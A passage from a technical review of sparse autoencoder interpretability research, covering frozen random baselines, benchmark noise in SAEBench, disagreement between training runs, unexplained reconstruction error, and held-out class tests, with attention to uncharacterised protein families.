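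This is probably the study's most damaging result for uncharacterised inputs. Protein families that biologists have neglected are often rare in the training data too. If a motif occurs in one protein in 100,000, the five million sequences that Simon and Zou used would contain about 50 examples. An autoencoder without a feature for the motif would reconstruct those 50 activations from features for more common patterns. Their names would then describe the protein as something familiar, and the reconstruction error might look normal.

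An unnamed pattern can still be common, and a dictionary has a much better chance of finding a common pattern than a rare one. Training on more members of a rare family would help find that family's patterns, but a researcher searching a whole database doesn't know in advance which family to choose.

### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

For the second test, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features and about 160 active at a time. Alongside the ordinary version, they trained three with restrictions:

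- The frozen decoder has random dictionary directions that never change, so only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but its cosine with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or more.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder rows, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each feature. Only the thresholds and the dictionary directions learn.

If the usual tests measure whether an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, a normally trained autoencoder should score much higher than the random baselines. The table gives the results for BatchTopK at layer 12.

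| Measure | Ordinary | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best feature for a labelled concept, such as a text's language or a person's profession. The causal editing test replaces some feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language people speak there. The editing score averages success at changing the country and at preserving the language.

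Another test measured interpretability. A language model described each of 200 random features based on up to 15 texts. A language model then used the description to separate 50 texts that activate the feature from 50 that don't. The ordinary autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.87.

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match ordinary training, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the other two from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline came close on every measure. They made 30 comparisons for each measure, across two designs, two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. Ordinary training was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. "Match" is too strong, but the gaps are still much smaller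 than one would expect between learned and random features.

### How random the baselines are

The probing and interpretability scores depend entirely on when a feature is active, and only freezing the encoder makes that random. When the decoder is frozen, its directions are random, but the encoder can still learn to respond to a concept, as a probe does. The frozen encoder had the lowest probing score, and only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5. The interpretability test therefore separates learned from random activity. More surprisingly, random encoder rows still produced some clear features. A likely reason is that similar texts have similar activations, so the texts furthest along almost any direction tend to share something.

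The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. In 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of the 73,728 random starting directions has a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given true direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the good scores can't come from meaningful directions. But a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still have a considerable overlap, a cosine of 0.6, with a true feature at right angles to that starting direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which would reduce this overlap to about 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, and the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64. Partial alignment might therefore explain some of the editing score but very little of the probing score.

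Some editing scores are close because ordinary training scores little better than an edit that changes nothing. Such an edit scores about 0.5, since it never changes the first fact but always preserves the second. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for ordinary training. Nearly all the scores for that model lie between these two values, so a baseline within 0.02 of ordinary training may have done almost nothing. The comparison at layer 12 of Gemma is more informative, because ordinary training scores well above 0.5 there.

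Even ordinary training may leave many directions near their random starting points. In one JumpReLU run, most directions had hardly moved after 5 per cent of the training, but explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. This suggests that an autoencoder can get most of its reconstruction quality by selecting well among nearly random directions. However, Korznikov and colleagues tracked the directions only during the first tenth of training, so many could have moved later.

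The gap between the frozen and ordinary versions was about the same for TopK as for the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK succeeded on synthetic data only because the setup was simple. They may be right, but these scores can't show it, because a tie on a test that barely separates learned features from random ones isn't evidence of how many true features TopK found.

They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method, which seems right. A dictionary may contain the model's real features and still score only slightly above a random baseline, but a good score no longer proves that it contains them. The same baselines would be useful for protein models. Simon and Zou's shuffled-weights control left the dictionary free to learn, so freezing parts of the dictionary would show how many of the 143 matched concepts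 depend on what it learned.

A description can also score well on interpretability and still fit badly. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that represent first letters. Their rule for the feature that best covered words beginning with "b" had an F1 of 0.93 on a small test sample but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The feature was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and such features generally seemed to represent something like "this letter near the start". As with the protein descriptions, testing on a fixed number of active and inactive examples favoured a description that was too broad.

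### How reliable the benchmarks are

Noise in test scores is another reason learned and random features can look alike. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues used SAEBench for probing and editing. Chanin first scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. He used the spread of those scores to compute how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is likely to be real.

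| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The second row describes the kind of probing used in the frozen-baseline study, where the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller than 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over three training runs, but the gap was still not significant.

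Two of the tests were misleading as well as noisy. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on deliberately biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. The researcher removes the features most associated with the irrelevant property and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features that matter most to one probe and checks whether this harms that probe more than the others. When Chanin tested four autoencoders throughout training, removing 500 features at a time, both scores fell. Taken literally, this would mean that the autoencoders got worse with training. He recommends against using either test to compare autoencoders.

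The remaining tests could separate very different autoencoders but had trouble with similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures clearly showed differences between the variants beyond chance variation. On several others, including probing with one feature on the smaller set of datasets, a different variant scored best in each of the three repetitions. Rankings also varied between tests, with an average correlation of 0.44 for very different autoencoders and 0.08 for similar ones.

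Developers usually improve autoencoders through small changes of this kind, so some published improvements may be luck. Four of the seven measures that worked were measures of reconstruction, and none of the others was as steady as the squared error. But the synthetic tests showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct well while finding almost none of the true features. The measures that rank autoencoders most consistently may therefore reflect something that matters little for interpretation.

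Chanin found that the most reliable test beyond reconstruction was probing on the 113 labelled datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled. Even with that many datasets, the test distinguished poorly between variants of the same design. No comparable set of labelled data exists for uncharacterised proteins.

### Disagreement between training runs

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that retraining an autoencoder often produces a different dictionary. As Choi and colleagues recount, the differences can be substantial even when the data and settings stay the same and only the random seed changes. If a dictionary held the model's true features, retraining should reproduce it. A feature that appears in only one run might be an accident of the starting weights, or it might be a real feature that the other run missed.

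Choi and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the encoder. A single pass through the encoder can get the strengths wrong where a search for the sparsest code would get them right. Training then adjusts the dictionary to suit these wrong strengths, and the errors may differ between runs. In their tests on synthetic data with 3,072 true features, searching for better strengths with a trained ReLU dictionary raised the correlation with the true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 features, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17, because the dictionary's directions were wrong.

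Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning, therefore removes the encoder and searches throughout training. Each update has four steps:

1. For every activation in the batch, search for non-negative strengths that minimise the squared error plus an L1 penalty.
2. Keep the features this selects, and recompute their strengths without the penalty, which had made them too small.
3. Find pairs of active features whose directions are nearly the same, and penalise the similarity so that the dictionary doesn't fill up with duplicates.
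4. Hold the strengths fixed and adjust the dictionary to reduce the remaining error.

Choi and colleagues tested this search in 16 synthetic settings that combined four dictionary sizes with four degrees of inequality in how often features occur. The search recovered nearly all the true directions and strengths in every setting, including those where ordinary autoencoders failed. However, the synthetic activations were exact sparse sums, as the search assumes. On two vision models and two language models, the directions agreed between runs 17.6 per cent better than the average for six ordinary autoencoder designs, and the strengths 35.9 per cent better. The gains would be smaller against the best of the six. Running a separate search for every activation also takes more computation than a single pass through an encoder.

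On real models, Choi and colleagues could measure only agreement between runs. In their synthetic tests, agreement correlated with true recovery across methods and settings, at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths, which supports using it as a substitute for correctness. Measuring it requires no labels, which makes it attractive for poorly understood inputs. But runs can agree on a wrong answer, since principal component analysis, for example, normally returns the same axes each time on the same data, whether or not they correspond to anything in the model.

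A researcher who kept only the features that recur would also lose many rare ones. Peng and colleagues found that common features were more likely to persist when the dictionary size changed. Suppose each run independently has a 30 per cent chance of finding a particular rare motif. If she requires the motif to appear in both of two runs, she has a 9 per cent chance of keeping it. If she examines every feature from ten runs, she has a 97 per cent chance of seeing it, but she also has to sort through the features that each run produced by chance.

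### The unexplained remainder

Every dictionary for a real model leaves part of each activation unexplained, and Gao and colleagues' formula implied that adding features would never remove all of it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked what this remainder contains.

They took about 247,000 activations from each of several Gemma and Llama models, and fitted a linear map from each activation to the error that the autoencoder left on it. If the errors were random noise, the map would fail to predict them. In many cases it predicted about half of the error, though the figure ranged from 15 to 72 per cent across autoencoders. A linear probe for the size of the error explained between 70 and 95 per cent of the variation in most cases.

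A missing feature would produce this kind of predictable error. Suppose an activation is 2d₁ + 3d₂, where the directions d₁ and d₂ are at right angles, and the dictionary contains only d₁. The error is 3d₂, which a linear map can compute by projecting the activation onto d₂. The predictable part of the error also shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if larger dictionaries add missing features.

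The unpredictable part stayed roughly the same size at a given sparsity in the middle layers, however many features the dictionary had. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part separately, the ones trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed their input less well and had features that were harder to interpret. The model still seems to depend on the unpredictable part, because leaving out either part worsened its text predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. The model may therefore use information in a form that no dictionary of single directions can represent, but these experiments don't identify that form.

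If a small dictionary rebuilt a word's activation badly, a larger one usually did too. Researchers can therefore use reconstruction error as a warning sign without needing labels. If the error is unusually large across a protein family, the active features probably leave out something important about that family. A small error is less reassuring, because an autoencoder can sometimes rebuild a rare feature fairly well from unrelated common ones.

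### A class held out of training

Zhang and colleagues tested what a dictionary does with a concept that was absent from its training data, which the earlier tests do not cover. They ran Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten classes, through DINOv3, a vision model that turns each photograph into 768 numbers. They then trained some autoencoders on the results for all ten classes and others on the results for every class except tench, a kind of fish.

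To detect tench afterwards, they put the tench photographs back and ranked the features by how well each matched the class. They counted a photograph as tench if every feature in the chosen group was active.

| Design | F1 for tench, included in training | F1 for tench, held out |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

With tench in the training data, a single TopK feature reached 0.98. Without tench, the best result came from a group of features that the autoencoder had learned from the other nine classes. For ReLU, the group's precision was 0.94 and its recall 0.61, so the photographs it flagged as tench usually were, but it missed about four in ten tench photographs. Leaving tench out barely affected detection of the other classes.

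So a concept missing from the dictionary's training data can still produce a recognisable pattern in its features. But this was an easy test, partly because tench is the easiest class to separate from the others with a straight boundary. A linear classifier trained with labels on DINOv3's activations separated it almost perfectly, so the held-out dictionary had lost information that was easy to read from them. Zhang and colleagues also withheld the photographs only from the autoencoder, and DINOv3 may have learned about fish in its own training, whereas an obscure protein family might be unfamiliar to both the model and the dictionary.

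The researchers also needed labelled photographs of tench to choose the group of features. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such experiments could help with discovery, because if a dictionary represents one concept poorly and the others well, that concept may be new. But measuring how well a dictionary represents a concept requires labels for that concept. The experiment therefore supports reusing a dictionary for a newly identified class, but provides much less evidence about finding such a class.

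Without labels, a researcher could look directly for meaningful combinations of features. Zhang and colleagues had a language model describe the words that activated both features in pairs from Gemma-2-2B. A short rule fitted well for 31 per cent of pairs. One feature responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs about sorting, and together they picked out "add", "insert" and "delete", an idea that neither represented alone. Other pairs were often active together but had nothing recognisable in common. A dictionary of 12,288 features has about 75 million pairs, so a researcher would need a way to choose which ones to read.
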